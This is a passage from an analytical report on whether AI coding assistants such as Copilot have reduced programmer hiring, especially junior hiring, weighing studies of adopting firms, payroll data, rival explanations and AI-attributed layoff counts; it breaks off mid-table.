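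Staffing cuts could have the largest effect on hours if managers overestimate how much time AI saves. Suppose ten engineers each work 40 hours a week, and their firm expects AI to save 20% of their time. It cuts two posts, expecting the other eight engineers to do all the work in 40 hours each. If AI actually saves only 10%, those eight need 45 hours each, whereas the original ten would have needed 36. Developers in METR's first trial thought AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down, so a firm that relies on its engineers' estimates could easily make this mistake. None of these studies followed a team after such cuts, so they can't show how often this happens.

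## What happens to hiring in firms that adopt

Firms can shrink by hiring fewer people instead of cutting existing jobs, so hiring is the first place to look for an effect. The best evidence comes from the November 2026 version of Raymond and Dillon's paper, which tracks hiring, departures and headcount at 5,414 large firms from January 2021 to June 2025. They find that firms adopting Copilot hired fewer programmers, especially juniors, with no detectable rise in departures. But the size of the drop in hiring is very uncertain, and some other studies of adopting firms have found more hiring or no change.

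### Why comparing adopters with other firms misleads

Firms that bought Copilot differed from those that didn't long before they bought it, so simply comparing their hiring would not isolate Copilot's effect. In September 2022 the buyers averaged 10,754 workers and had grown by 10.5% in a year, while firms that still had no licence in mid-2025 averaged 4,218 workers and had grown by 5.4%. The buyers had also hired unusually fast in the technology boom of 2021 and slowed more sharply in 2022. Technical hiring across all the firms began to fall in March 2022, ten months before Copilot's enterprise version went on sale.

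Hiring and headcount can suggest opposite effects from the same coding assistant, as an example with invented numbers shows. A firm with 100 engineers hires 30 in a boom year while 10 leave. The next year it buys an assistant that has no effect, hires 15 engineers and loses another 10. The assistant seems to have destroyed jobs if we look at hiring, which halved, and to have created them if we look at headcount, which rose from 120 to 125.

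Raymond and Dillon get the same contradiction from real data when they compare adopters with other firms in two common ways:

| Starting point for the comparison | Technical hiring | Technical headcount |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The month each firm adopted Copilot | −5% | +2% |
| The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 | −10% | +7% |

All four results are statistically significant. In the first comparison, adjusting for industry and firm size reduces the fall in hiring to 3%, but headcount still rises by 2%. A researcher could therefore use data from the same firms to argue either that AI cuts technical jobs or that it creates them.

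### How contract reviews help

A comparison of hiring is fair only if firms adopt at different times for reasons unrelated to their hiring plans. GitHub's contracts come close to meeting this condition because every firm in the sample already had one that came up for review about once a year, and buying Copilot was much easier during a review than at other times.

Raymond and Dillon used GitHub's December 2022 records to find the date of each firm's first review after the January 2023 launch. A firm with a review in February had an early chance to buy, and a firm with a review in November had a late one. The review month usually depended on when the firm had first signed with GitHub, often years earlier. They compared firms that had reached their review with firms still waiting. This is a difference-in-differences design based on the review date, which managers didn't choose with Copilot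 in mind, rather than the adoption date, which they did choose.

Firms with early and late reviews were in similar industries and had similar hiring, departures and growth before the launch. They differed mainly in size, because GitHub's salespeople earned commission on the value of contracts and had pursued the largest customers early in the year. Allowing large and small firms to follow different hiring trends barely changes the results. Firms didn't rush to buy Copilot before their review. In each month before the review, about 4% of firms without Copilot bought it, and the rate jumped only in the month of the review.

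The comparison gets weaker over time. Firms have reviews about every 12 months, so few are still waiting for their first one when another firm is a year past its own. The twelve-month results therefore depend heavily on the few firms with unusually late reviews, which is probably one reason the results are imprecise.

### Hiring a year after the review

Twelve months after their review, firms were 19.3 percentage points more likely to have Copilot than firms still waiting for one. The table shows how their technical workforce (including software, data, cybersecurity and infrastructure engineers) had changed by then. The intervals are calculated from the paper's standard errors.

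| Outcome after 12 months | Estimated change | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Technical hires per month | −7.6% | −14% to −0.4% |
| Technical departures per month | +2.9% | −5% to +12% |
| Technical headcount | −1.6% | −5% to +2% |

The fall in hiring began about five months after the review and grew gradually. It is barely statistically significant in the monthly data. When the data are grouped by quarter, the fall is about the same size (7%) but no longer significant.

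Firms seem to have wanted fewer people. They had 14% fewer technical vacancies open, though this estimate is also borderline. The vacancies stayed open for about as long as before, which suggests that firms were not struggling to fill them.

The result for departures suggests that firms did not adjust mainly through layoffs. It doesn't rule out some extra layoffs, because departures could have risen by as much as 12%.

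### From reviewed firms to adopting firms

The 7.6% fall is an average over all the firms that reached a review. About 19 in 100 of these firms had Copilot a year later because of the review. The other 81 had either bought it anyway or still didn't have it. If a review affects hiring only by leading firms to adopt Copilot, those 19 must account for the whole fall.

To work out how much their hiring fell, Raymond and Dillon divide one effect by the other. They measure changes in log points, and a change of −0.079 log points is the same as a 7.6% fall (e^−0.079 = 0.924). So:

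−0.079 / 0.193 ≈ −0.41 log points

e^−0.41 ≈ 0.66

Firms that adopted because of the review made about 34% fewer technical hires a month. In the quarterly data, the drop is 0.34 log points, or 29%, which is the figure in the paper's abstract.

The 29% figure is very uncertain. Its confidence interval includes zero, running from −0.948 to 0.088 log points, or from 61% fewer hires to 9% more. In July, Raymond and Dillon had presented a monthly estimate of 36%, with an interval of 3% to 65%. A fall of about a third is the best single estimate, but a fall of a tenth would also fit the data.

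The estimate also applies only to firms that bought Copilot because a review prompted them to. The most eager firms bought it without waiting for a review and may have responded differently, for example because they had more new software they wanted to build.

### Why headcount barely moves

The average firm hires 17.7 technical workers a month, so a fall of 7.6% means 1.35 fewer hires a month, or about 16 a year, which is only 2% of its 823 technical workers. Raymond and Dillon note that this is close to their estimate of a 1.6% fall in headcount.

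Their calculation assumes that hiring was 7.6% lower all year, but it fell gradually. Adding up the monthly estimates gives only about seven fewer hires, or less than 1% of technical staff. Either number is too small for the study to detect. The researchers calculate that the gap would have to last about two years, and reach roughly 3.5%, before it became statistically significant.

The effect is larger at a firm that adopted because of its review. If such a firm made 34% fewer hires for a full year, it would have about 72 fewer technical staff, or 9%. So the lack of a detectable change in average headcount is weak evidence that adopters still want as many engineers.

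### Juniors in coding jobs

The fall in hiring was concentrated among juniors whose jobs involve a lot of coding. Raymond and Dillon compared eight technical roles by code intensity, their measure of how much of a job is coding. Estimated junior hiring fell in each of the four most code-intensive roles (software, application, data and quality-assurance engineering) and rose in each of the other four. Neither code intensity nor seniority alone predicted where hiring fell.

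These are the estimates for firms that adopted because of a review:

| Group | Change in quarterly hires | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Junior software engineers | −40% | −72% to +1% |
| Experienced software engineers | −15% | −56% to +64% |
| Systems and infrastructure engineers | +24% | −22% to +122% |

The paper describes hiring of experienced workers as unaffected, but the confidence interval is so wide that it includes a 50% fall. The estimated 40% fall in junior hiring is not statistically significant either, though only narrowly.

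The pattern is better supported than any of these percentages. Among all firms that reached a review, junior hiring fell relative to experienced hiring by about 20% more in code-intensive roles than in others, a highly significant difference. The displacement view predicts this difference, which a general hiring freeze would not produce.

Firms may also have moved some of their junior hiring into other technical work. Before Copilot, 72% of junior technical hires went into code-intensive roles, and the estimates imply that adoption cuts this share to 52%. A graduate who can't get a job writing software might therefore still get one running the systems that software depends on.

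The number of experienced software engineers that firms hired didn't change detectably, but these hires were better qualified. They had 1.3 more years since their first degree, and the share with a master's or doctorate rose by 4.7 percentage points. Junior hires were no better qualified than before. Hiring from outside the firm fell by 13%, while the number of posts filled from within held steady.

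The estimated 1.3-year increase in experience looks too large to take literally. It is an average over all the firms that reached a review, but only about a fifth of them adopted because of the review. If only those firms had changed whom they hired, their new engineers would need to average nearly seven years more experience than the usual 8.7. Many profiles also lack a graduation date. Firms may well have become choosier, but probably by less than estimated.

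Raymond and Dillon also looked for a shift in hiring towards India, where engineers cost less. They found no sign of one, but they could have missed a rise or fall in hiring there of as much as a third.

### Whether Copilot caused the fall

The main worry is that contract reviews affect hiring other than through Copilot adoption. For instance, a firm might set its budget around the same time of year and cut recruitment then. Raymond and Dillon tested this by pretending that each firm's review had taken place a year earlier, before Copilot was on sale, and found no significant effect on hiring or departures.

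This test covers only two quarters after the pretend review, while most of the fall after real reviews came in the third and fourth. By the second quarter, technical hiring was an estimated 3% lower after the pretend review and 5% lower after a real one. Neither figure is significant, and they are too close together to show that real reviews had a different effect. The test is more reassuring about junior software engineers, whose hiring didn't fall after the pretend reviews.

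A second test looked at the hiring of accountants, whom 98% of the firms employ. If the reviews had coincided with a company-wide hiring freeze, or with the purchase of AI tools for the whole office, firms should have hired fewer accountants as well. Estimated accountant hiring instead rose by 3.5%, which was not statistically significant. This result and the contrast between technical roles make a general freeze an unlikely explanation. A budget cut aimed at junior programmers is harder to rule out, but there is no obvious reason it would follow GitHub's review dates.

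Errors in the data could have hidden part of the effect. The researchers matched GitHub's customers by name to employment records built mainly from LinkedIn profiles, and 17 of the 100 automatic matches they checked were wrong. Pairing a review date with the wrong firm's hiring usually makes an effect look smaller. Dillon works for Microsoft, which sells Copilot, but it isn't clear which result Microsoft would prefer.

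Even if Copilot did reduce hiring, it explains only part of the slowdown at these firms. Between 2022 and 2024, average technical hiring fell from 55.3 people a quarter to 39.2. Raymond and Dillon estimate that Copilot accounts for 19% of that fall if only the firms that adopted because of a review cut back, and 51% if every adopter cut back by the same proportion. The rest could come from higher interest rates, a correction after overhiring during the pandemic, changes to US tax rules on software research, or other uses of AI.

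### Expectations, newer tools and other employers

The data can't show whether managers hired fewer people because Copilot had saved time or because they expected AI to save time soon. Hiring fell gradually as firms rolled out licences, which is consistent with real time savings, but managers may also have come to expect more from the tool as they saw it in use.

Later hiring would help distinguish the two explanations. Suppose Copilot lets the average firm do the same work with 10% fewer technical staff, or 82 people. A firm that hires six fewer people a month would make that reduction in about 14 months. After that it would only have to replace people who leave, so hiring would recover to about 16 a month, close to the original 17.7, but the 82 jobs would not come back. If managers had instead expected too much of Copilot, they would be short of staff, and hiring would rise above its old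 level for a while.

The study also covers only the period before agents became common. Agents could reduce junior hiring further and start to affect experienced engineers. The same method could test for these effects, because vendors also sell new AI products at scheduled reviews.

When large, established firms hire fewer people, those they turn away may still find work elsewhere. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) mentions anecdotal reports of graduates joining smaller firms that used to struggle to attract them, but notes that the available studies don't yet follow the affected workers to their next jobs. The effect on the whole market could also be worse than the effect on adopters, because competitors that lose business to adopters may cut jobs too.

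### Why other studies of adopting firms disagree

The other studies define adoption differently, choose different firms for comparison, and count different things:

| Study | Adopters | Compared with | Main result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raymond and Dillon | Firms that bought Copilot because of a review | Firms awaiting a review | 29–34% fewer technical hires |
| Hosseini and Lichtinger | Firms that advertised for staff to introduce generative AI | All other firms | 9% fewer junior employees |
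| Baird and colleagues | Firms that bought Copilot | Similar firms without it | 3–5% higher chance of hiring a software engineer in a given month |
| Chen and Stratton | Firms that adopted coding agents | Firms that hadn't yet adopted them | No significant change in employment |

*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) provides the broadest evidence, covering about 281,000 US firms and all occupations. Hosseini and Lichtinger searched nearly 200 million job adverts for posts dedicated to bringing generative AI into a firm's work, and counted the 10,433 firms that had placed one by March 2025 as adopters. Junior employment at adopters and other firms followed the same path until the end of 2022. Six quarters later it was 9% lower at the adopters, while senior employment showed no break in trend. The cause was lower hiring, as in Raymond and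 Dillon's study; departures of juniors fell.

The May 2026 version of the paper misleadingly reports that adopters' junior hiring fell by about 80%. Adopters hired four fewer juniors a quarter, and the paper divides this by the average for all firms of about five. But adopters are much larger than other firms, and the paper's figures suggest they hire about 15 juniors a quarter. Against that baseline, the fall is roughly 27%, close to Raymond and Dillon's estimate for technical hires.

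The timing of the fall casts doubt on any claim that using AI caused it. The fall began in early 2023, just after ChatGPT appeared, but more than half of the adopters placed their first such advert in 2024 or later. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms stopped hiring for work they expected AI to take over soon. In a second analysis, they measure junior employment relative to the date of each firm's first advert. It was steady for the two years before the advert, began to fall about two quarters after it, and was 8% lower after two years. This links the fall more closely to adoption, though a firm may start using AI well before or after it advertises.

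Managers still chose when to adopt, so something else could have changed at the same time. Hosseini and Lichtinger checked whether rising interest rates might explain the result, and found that adopters had not cut junior jobs more than other firms after earlier, unexpected rate rises. But the rises of 2022–23 were much larger. Cerina, Nobili and Rosso (2026) give another reason for caution in *Generative AI and Posted Labor Demand*. They find that adverts for junior jobs in occupations exposed to AI began to fall behind those for senior jobs in 2021–22, and that the trend did not change when ChatGPT was released. They studied occupations rather than adopting firms, so this doesn't directly contradict Hosseini and Lichtinger.

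The main evidence of more hiring among firms that adopt comes from researchers at LinkedIn and GitHub, both owned by Microsoft. In *Firms' GitHub Copilot adoption and labor market outcomes for software engineers*, Baird, Carpanelli and colleagues (2026) study about 26,000 firms between 2018 and 2024. They find that Copilot adopters were 3–5% more likely to hire a software engineer in a given month, mainly because of more entry-level hiring.

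This result can coexist with a fall in the number of hires. A firm that hires one engineer in March and one in April, instead of ten in March and none in April, doubles its monthly chance of hiring but hires 80% fewer people. Raymond and Dillon found that firms made fewer hires but were about as likely as before to hire someone.

Differences between the firms probably explain some of the gap too. Baird and colleagues compared adopters with firms that looked similar, but similar-looking firms can have very different plans for growth. They found no sign in stock prices that adopters were doing better financially beforehand, and hiring rose more at firms that used Copilot more widely. But a firm that plans to expand its engineering team might also buy more licences. Carpanelli told the engineer Arturo Amor, in *How AI coding assistants are reshaping enterprise demand for skills*, that early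 adopters tend to be better resourced and more technically mature, and that the increase partly reflects this. She also thinks agents may shift demand towards senior engineers.

Studies that find no effect can still be consistent with a fall in hiring. Chen and Stratton's data can't rule out a 13.8% fall in the number of engineers, which is more than a one-third cut in hiring would cause in a year. Hosseini and Lichtinger also cite a Danish study by Humlum and Vestergaard that found no effect of AI adoption on workers' earnings or hours. Those measures cover people who already have jobs, so they could stay the same while firms hired fewer new workers.

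European evidence also suggests that hiring is where to look for an effect. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites French data in which firms hired fewer young people into highly exposed jobs and also ended fewer of their contracts. In Sweden, according to Hosseini and Lichtinger, employment of 22–25-year-olds in highly exposed occupations fell by about 5.5% relative to less exposed occupations at the same employers. Neither result separates firms that had adopted AI from those that hadn't, so they can't show that adoption was the cause. Swedish law also gives employers reasons to protect longer-serving staff, so cuts made for any reason could fall on young workers.

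## Whether AI explains the loss of junior programming jobs

Copilot explains only part of the slowdown in technical hiring at the large firms that Raymond and Dillon studied. Interest rates, tax rules and the technology industry's hiring plans also changed around the time AI tools arrived. The better these other explanations fit the evidence, the less of the loss of junior jobs can be attributed to AI.

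### What the payroll records show

In the August 2026 version of their study, Brynjolfsson and colleagues use payroll records from ADP, which runs the payroll for firms that employ more than 26 million US workers. They follow a fixed set of ADP's client firms, with 3.5–5 million full-time workers, from January 2021 to June 2026. They rank occupations by exposure, meaning how much of the work a language model could help with, and split the list into five groups. Software developers are in the most exposed group, along with accountants and customer service staff.

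From ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to June 2026, employment of people aged 22–25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). The same calculation gave a gap of 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. Young people in the most exposed jobs also became less likely to leave their employers, so the gap came from hiring.

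According to Stanford's 2026 AI Index, employment of software developers aged 22–25 has fallen by nearly 20% since late 2022 (reported in Batycka, 2026). The title of Batycka's article, *Software Developer Jobs Have Dropped 20% Since 2022*, wrongly applies the fall to developers of all ages. The October 2026 update of the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's payroll dashboard shows a sharp fall in the number of developers aged 22–25, a modest fall in the next-youngest groups and growth among older developers. The 20% figure is the fall in the number of young developers, while the 19% figure compares young people in AI-exposed jobs with those in other jobs.

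Employment of young people in exposed jobs might have fallen because their firms did badly. To allow for this, Brynjolfsson and colleagues also compare more and less exposed jobs within the same firm in the same month, which cancels out anything that affects the whole firm equally. In November 2025, they reported a relative fall of 16% with this method. The latest estimates are about 7% for the most exposed group and 11% for the second most exposed.

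These results also depend on which firms the study includes. Under the stricter inclusion rules of the original August 2025 version, the fall in the most exposed group was 11% in the original data but is now 5% and not statistically significant. The estimate shrank after the researchers improved how they link ADP's occupation codes to the measures of AI exposure and filled in some of the occupation codes missing for about 30% of workers. The within-firm evidence is therefore weaker than before for the group that includes software developers.

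ADP's clients also differ from the average employer. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap in employment growth between the young workers most and least exposed to AI was 13 percentage points in ADP's payroll data, but only 2 points, and not statistically significant, in the American Community Survey, a large government survey of households. In professional services, information and finance, which include software companies and banks, the gap was similar in both sources, at 23 points in the payroll data and 21 in the survey. The payroll data are therefore probably a better guide to young programmers than to young workers in general.

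### Testing the other explanations

Brynjolfsson and colleagues test several rival explanations by adjusting for how strongly each would affect an occupation. Their estimates compare the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI with the least exposed fifth, using firms with records going back to 2018. The intervals are calculated from the study's standard errors.

| Adjusted for | Gap in employment growth, ages 22–25 (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
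| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | −18 | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 | −26 to −10 |
| Remote work | −15 | −24 to −6 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9 | −19 to +1 |
| All three | −8 | −19 to +3 |

Adjusting for education changes the estimates most. Jobs exposed to AI tend to require degrees, and the pandemic may have left recent graduates less prepared for work. But AI is especially good at the kind of knowledge universities teach, so adjusting for education may also remove part of AI's effect. The researchers therefore treat the estimates with and without this adjustment as a range. Poorly prepared graduates can't be the whole explanation, because young people's employment also weakened in exposed jobs that few graduates do.

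### Interest rates

Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), in *Looking for the Ladder*, argue that the decline began too early for AI to explain it. Both are economists at Google, which sells AI, but others have raised the same problem. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, calls the timing somewhat surprising because AI models could do so little in 2022. It cites two papers that find hiring in occupations exposed to AI began to fall after the US Federal Reserve started raising interest rates in March 2022, but before ChatGPT appeared eight months later.

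Higher interest rates could hurt juniors most because the benefit of hiring them comes later. Suppose training a junior costs a firm $100,000 now and earns it $115,000 three years later. If the firm borrows at 3%, it will owe about $109,000 by then and come out ahead, but at 6% it will owe about $119,000 and lose money.

This explanation fits the start of the decline better than what followed, because the gap kept widening after interest rates stopped rising and began to fall. Adjusting for interest rates also leaves the estimate unchanged, but that test is less convincing for programmers because it measures each occupation's sensitivity using rate changes before 2020. Those changes mostly affected jobs in goods-producing industries, so the test may miss how the 2022 increases affected software firms.

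The two sides disagree more about what came later than about the early decline. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, a February 2026 update by Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that, with the fullest set of adjustments, the decline became statistically significant only in 2024. The lab says factors other than AI probably caused the earlier falls.

### Over-hiring and a slow job market

Over-hiring in 2021 could make the number of young developers fall and the number of older ones grow even if AI had no effect. Suppose a firm normally hires ten 22-year-old engineers a year, so it has 40 engineers aged 22–25. It hires 20 a year in 2021 and 2022, which brings the number to 60. If it then goes back to hiring ten a year, it will have 40 again by the end of 2026, a fall of a third. The people it hired during the boom will still work there but will have moved into an older age group.

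A correction for over-hiring should end once the number of young engineers returns to its old level. In the payroll data, however, employment among the most exposed young workers rose about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed by mid-2020, lost that gain by November 2022, and then fell to about 17 points below its pre-pandemic position. The researchers also found no meaningful change in how quickly people aged out of the 22–25 group. Both results cover all exposed occupations, so over-hiring could still explain more of the fall among developers, whose employers hired unusually fast in 2021.

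Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo also attributes young people's difficulties to a job market in which firms do little hiring or firing (Fortune, 2026). That would hurt new graduates most, because they need someone to hire them. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues find a similar gap between jobs more and less exposed to AI among 18–21-year-olds and in occupations that don't require a degree. A general slowdown doesn't explain why young people in more exposed jobs struggle more.

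### Tax, offshoring and remote work

From 2022, US firms could no longer deduct the full cost of developing software in the year they paid it. Suppose a start-up earns $1 million and spends it all on engineers. With a full deduction, it owes no tax. If it has to spread the cost evenly over five years, it can deduct only $200,000 in the first year. At a tax rate of 21%, it owes $168,000 even though it has spent everything it earned.

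The tax change could explain why software firms hired fewer engineers, but it applied to the salaries of developers of all ages, so it doesn't explain why the number of older developers grew. It also doesn't explain why young people lost ground in other exposed jobs. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out computer occupations, the gap stays at 19 percentage points in their data from 2021, and leaving out technology firms reduces it to 17. However, the first test excludes programmers, so it can't rule out that the tax change affected them.

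Offshoring has a similar problem as an explanation for the wider pattern, because exposed young workers also lost ground in jobs that are hard to do remotely and therefore hard to move abroad, such as bank teller and receptionist. Programming is much easier to move. Raymond and Dillon found no shift in hiring towards India among firms that adopted Copilot, but they could have missed a sizeable one.

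Remote work might hurt juniors by making it harder to learn from colleagues. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), Lambert and Schindler find that remote work can explain the falling share of juniors among new hires in jobs exposed to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the same method to payroll records and found that AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share, but remote work did not. The disagreement may come from the data, since Lambert and Schindler use online professional profiles and job adverts and identify juniors by role instead of age.

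None of these explanations obviously predicts the link between job losses and the way people use AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used records of conversations with Claude to distinguish occupations where people mostly hand over whole tasks to the AI from those where they mostly work through tasks with it. A one-standard-deviation increase in handing over whole tasks was associated with employment growth about 10 percentage points lower among 22–25-year-olds, 4 points lower among 26–30-year-olds, and almost no different among people over 40. This is the study's best evidence that AI played a part, but it isn't conclusive, because people may automate the kinds of work that firms were already cutting or sending abroad.

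The most plausible explanation is that higher interest rates and the end of the hiring boom started the decline, and that AI has contributed more since 2024. The payroll study can't show how much more. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, write that they can't yet say definitively whether AI is causing the changes.

### Evidence from Denmark and South Korea

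Humlum and Vestergaard find similar differences by age in Denmark, according to *AI Economic Indicators*. But employment changes at firms were unrelated to whether the firm encouraged AI use. If using AI at work caused the fall in junior employment, the fall should have been larger at firms that encouraged AI use, as it was among adopters in some US studies.

The Danish result is therefore evidence against a direct effect of adoption. It doesn't rule out a broader effect, because many people use AI without their employer's encouragement, and managers' expectations of AI could reduce junior hiring at any firm.

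*Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (Yu and Moon, 2026) reports that IT job adverts in South Korea fell by 43% between 2023 and 2024, and that only 4.4% of them were for entry-level posts. It also says that the largest technology companies have mostly stopped recruiting graduates in cohorts and now hire experienced people as they need them. The AI tools of 2024 mostly completed code and answered questions, so they are unlikely to be the main reason for such a sudden drop.

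Yu and Moon cite the Bank of Korea's view that wages in Korea adjust slowly and firms protect existing staff, so newcomers are hurt most when conditions change. As in Sweden, a gap between age groups is therefore weak evidence that AI was the cause.

### Programmers, developers and job adverts

A large loss of junior jobs can have little effect on national totals because juniors are a small group. People aged 22–25 made up 7.4% of workers in the ADP sample in November 2022. If their share of developers is similar, a 20% fall in the number of young developers would reduce the total by only 1.5%, and 2% growth among older developers would more than offset it. The job market for graduates could therefore be poor even though Bessen counted a record 2.5 million US developers in February 2026.

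ADP Research found that the US employed fewer software developers in January 2024 than six years earlier. That is hard to reconcile with official figures, which show growth. ADP's clients may not be typical of the firms that employ developers, and the two sources may also classify jobs differently.

Official statistics count computer programmers separately from developers, and Yu and Moon cite a 27.5% fall in programmer employment between 2023 and 2025. But the occupation is now small, and the fall amounts to roughly 130,000 jobs if about 350,000 programmers remained in 2025, half the peak of the early 2000s. The number of developers grew by over 400,000 between late 2022 and early 2026, so growth in developer jobs could have made up for all the lost programmer jobs.

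AI may have contributed to the divergence between programmer and developer employment, since programmers mainly write code to a specification, which is what AI does best. But the shift from programmers to developers began two decades ago and was partly a change of job titles, so the fall in the number of programmers is, on its own, weak evidence of AI's effect.

Crane and Soto avoid much of this problem by grouping programming-intensive jobs together. The slowdown they found remains after accounting for weaker growth in the industries that employ coders, which suggests that a weak technology industry isn't the full explanation. Their analysis doesn't separate the effect of AI from the effects of the tax change or offshoring, which could also affect coders more than their colleagues.

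Evidence from job adverts on the timing is also inconclusive. Wang and colleagues find that the average share of advertised tasks that AI could greatly speed up rose until early 2022, fell through 2023 and then partly recovered. The peak came close to the first interest rate rise, although the data cover all occupations, not just programming. Adverts for senior jobs changed before those for junior jobs, mostly because firms advertised a different mix of jobs. If firms had been using AI mainly to replace juniors, we might have expected junior adverts to change first.

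### Junior hiring at technology companies

SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers through LinkedIn profiles, has published some of the largest estimates of the fall in junior hiring. It found that hiring of junior software engineers was down 65% at large technology companies and 76% at start-ups compared with 2019, according to CTech's article *The AI coding apocalypse isn't happening, at least not for experienced engineers*.

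Experienced engineers fared much better than juniors. The 12 large companies hired 25% fewer people in 2025 than in 2019, but software engineers' share of hires rose from 46% to 55%, so the number of engineers hired fell by only about 10% (0.75 × 55/46 = 0.90). Early-stage start-ups hired 7% more engineers than in 2019. If juniors made up a fifth of start-ups' engineering hires in 2019, start-ups would have hired about 28% more experienced engineers in 2025.

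Junior hiring is far below its 2019 level, before the boom, which makes over-hiring a less convincing explanation. But the change since 2019 combines the effects of the pandemic, higher interest rates, remote work and AI, so the comparison can't show what caused the fall.

The payroll study includes few very small firms, so it would miss graduates who found work at new ones. SignalFire's start-up figures partly fill that gap. If they are right, early-stage start-ups aren't hiring the juniors whom large companies turn away. The figures are less informative about small firms in other industries, which may be hiring graduates to build software in-house.

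SignalFire's data depend on people updating their LinkedIn profiles, and graduates in their first job may be slower to do so than experienced engineers. Its analysis also leaves out layoffs and retirements, so it shows whom companies hired but not how many engineers they employ. SignalFire invests in technology companies, and its sample doesn't represent all employers of programmers.

### Where later seniors would come from

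Even if seniors and AI can do all the work now, someone has to replace the seniors when they retire. Suppose an industry employs 1,000 senior engineers, 40 retire each year, and 60% of juniors become seniors after six years. The industry has to hire about 67 juniors a year to replace the retirees. If it cuts junior hiring by 65%, it hires only 23 a year, of whom 14 become seniors six years later.

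For the first six years, the number of seniors doesn't change, because juniors hired before the cut keep being promoted. Then the industry starts losing 26 seniors a year, and after another ten years it has 740. It can't fix the shortage quickly, because new juniors need six years to train.

The shortage is a problem only if firms still need 1,000 seniors. If AI lets each one do 35% more work, about 740 can do the work of 1,000. If AI replaces engineers altogether within a few years, the lack of new seniors won't matter to firms. Firms that cut junior hiring therefore depend on AI improving quickly enough to make up for the people who were never trained.

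Yu and Moon studied how that training breaks down. In March 2026 they interviewed six South Korean engineers with at least six years' experience and eight students or recent graduates who hoped to become software engineers. Most of the senior engineers described using AI for simple fixes, debugging and documentation that they would once have given to juniors. One start-up founder, who had let many juniors go in late 2025, said "there was no impact whatsoever" and doubted that a junior could do anything better than a 100,000-won Claude subscription.

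The same founder saw a longer-term problem in that experienced engineers can judge AI's output because they have spent years making mistakes, but the next generation may not get that chance. Another engineer said that AI had made code very cheap to generate but that checking it was still expensive. If so, firms are giving up the simple work that taught people to check code just as that skill becomes more valuable.

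The students described losing practice before they started work. One wanted to do assignments without AI but felt forced to use ChatGPT because nearly everyone else was using it and getting almost perfect scores. This student got the same grade in two similar courses, but felt that one had taught the subject and the other had mostly taught how to use ChatGPT. Several senior engineers still expected juniors to arrive with hands-on experience.

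Yu and Moon recruited all 14 participants through their own contacts, and none of the eight younger ones had yet entered the profession. The study can show how training might fail, but not how often it fails or whether these students will become worse engineers.

In Anthropic's randomised trial, engineers who used AI understood a new library less well than those who coded by hand. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (Farrag, 2026) cites research from Anthropic as evidence that novices' skills atrophy. But the trial is better evidence that AI can weaken learning than that it erodes existing skills, because it only tested what people learned about an unfamiliar library. It also covered a single library, so it can't show whether people who use AI for years eventually catch up.

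Firms can use AI without giving up training. An engineer at a large Korean company told Yu and Moon that juniors there did much the same work as before, with AI as an extra tool. The researchers suggest that formal training programmes protect junior work at such companies, while start-ups assign tasks to whoever can finish them most cheaply. This hypothesis rests on only one such account, but firms could test it by reserving some real tasks for juniors and checking whether they learn to review code sooner.

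## Whether layoffs blamed on AI are caused by it

Payroll records don't show why a firm employs fewer people, but companies often give a reason when they announce layoffs. US employers cited AI for 121,401 job cuts from January to October 2026. An employer who cites AI can mean several things, and some employers have an interest in exaggerating its role.

### What the counts measure

The figure of 121,401 AI-attributed cuts comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs. It records the cuts US employers announce and the reasons they give. Another 20,992 followed in November, according to 中财网's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). Goldman Sachs economists count 208,000 layoffs attributed to AI from May 2023 to October 2026, according to Lichtenberg's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026).

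Challenger's total from 2023 to October 2026 is about 193,000, close to Goldman's. But both organisations count what companies announce, probably often the same announcements, so the agreement doesn't confirm that AI caused the cuts. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) points out that Challenger's count doesn't independently measure the cause of each cut.

Both counts cover all occupations, so they can't show how many programmers lost their jobs. Technology companies announced only 6,949 cuts for any reason in November (Blumenfeld 2026, *Challenger Report*), so at least two-thirds of that month's AI-attributed cuts must have been in other industries.

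The monthly figures also vary too much to reflect changes in what AI can do. Employers cited AI for a record 38,579 cuts in May, 1,265 in October and 20,992 in November. A few large announcements can produce swings like these. In November the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble said it would cut its product-supply workforce by 20–30% by 2030, partly through automation. Ohio, where the company is based, had 15,790 announced cuts that month, up from 1,380 a year earlier, so the November count probably includes many jobs that will disappear over several years.

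Some of the growth in the count of layoffs attributed to AI may be relabelling. Employers cited AI for 54,694 cuts in the first eleven months of 2025, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2025), and for 142,393 in the same months of 2026, about 88,000 more. Technology companies' cuts for all reasons rose by only about 25,000. If most of the AI-attributed cuts before November were at technology companies, as 中财网's account suggests, many of them replaced cuts that companies would previously have explained differently. AI may have become a more common cause of cuts, or companies may have started giving a new reason for the same kind of cut.

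The counts can also miss jobs that AI did eliminate. A firm that stops hiring announces no layoffs, and the large firms that adopted Copilot hired fewer people without a detectable rise in departures. Firms may also blame the economy for cuts that automation made possible. Goldman's Joseph Briggs finds that companies have historically saved automation layoffs for downturns (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). Firms would then make the layoffs when the economy weakened and leave the jobs unfilled afterward because the work had been automated.

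### Four meanings of an AI layoff

When a company says it is cutting jobs because of AI, it could be in any of four situations, or a mixture of them:

| Situation | Would the firm have cut the jobs without AI? | What should happen afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
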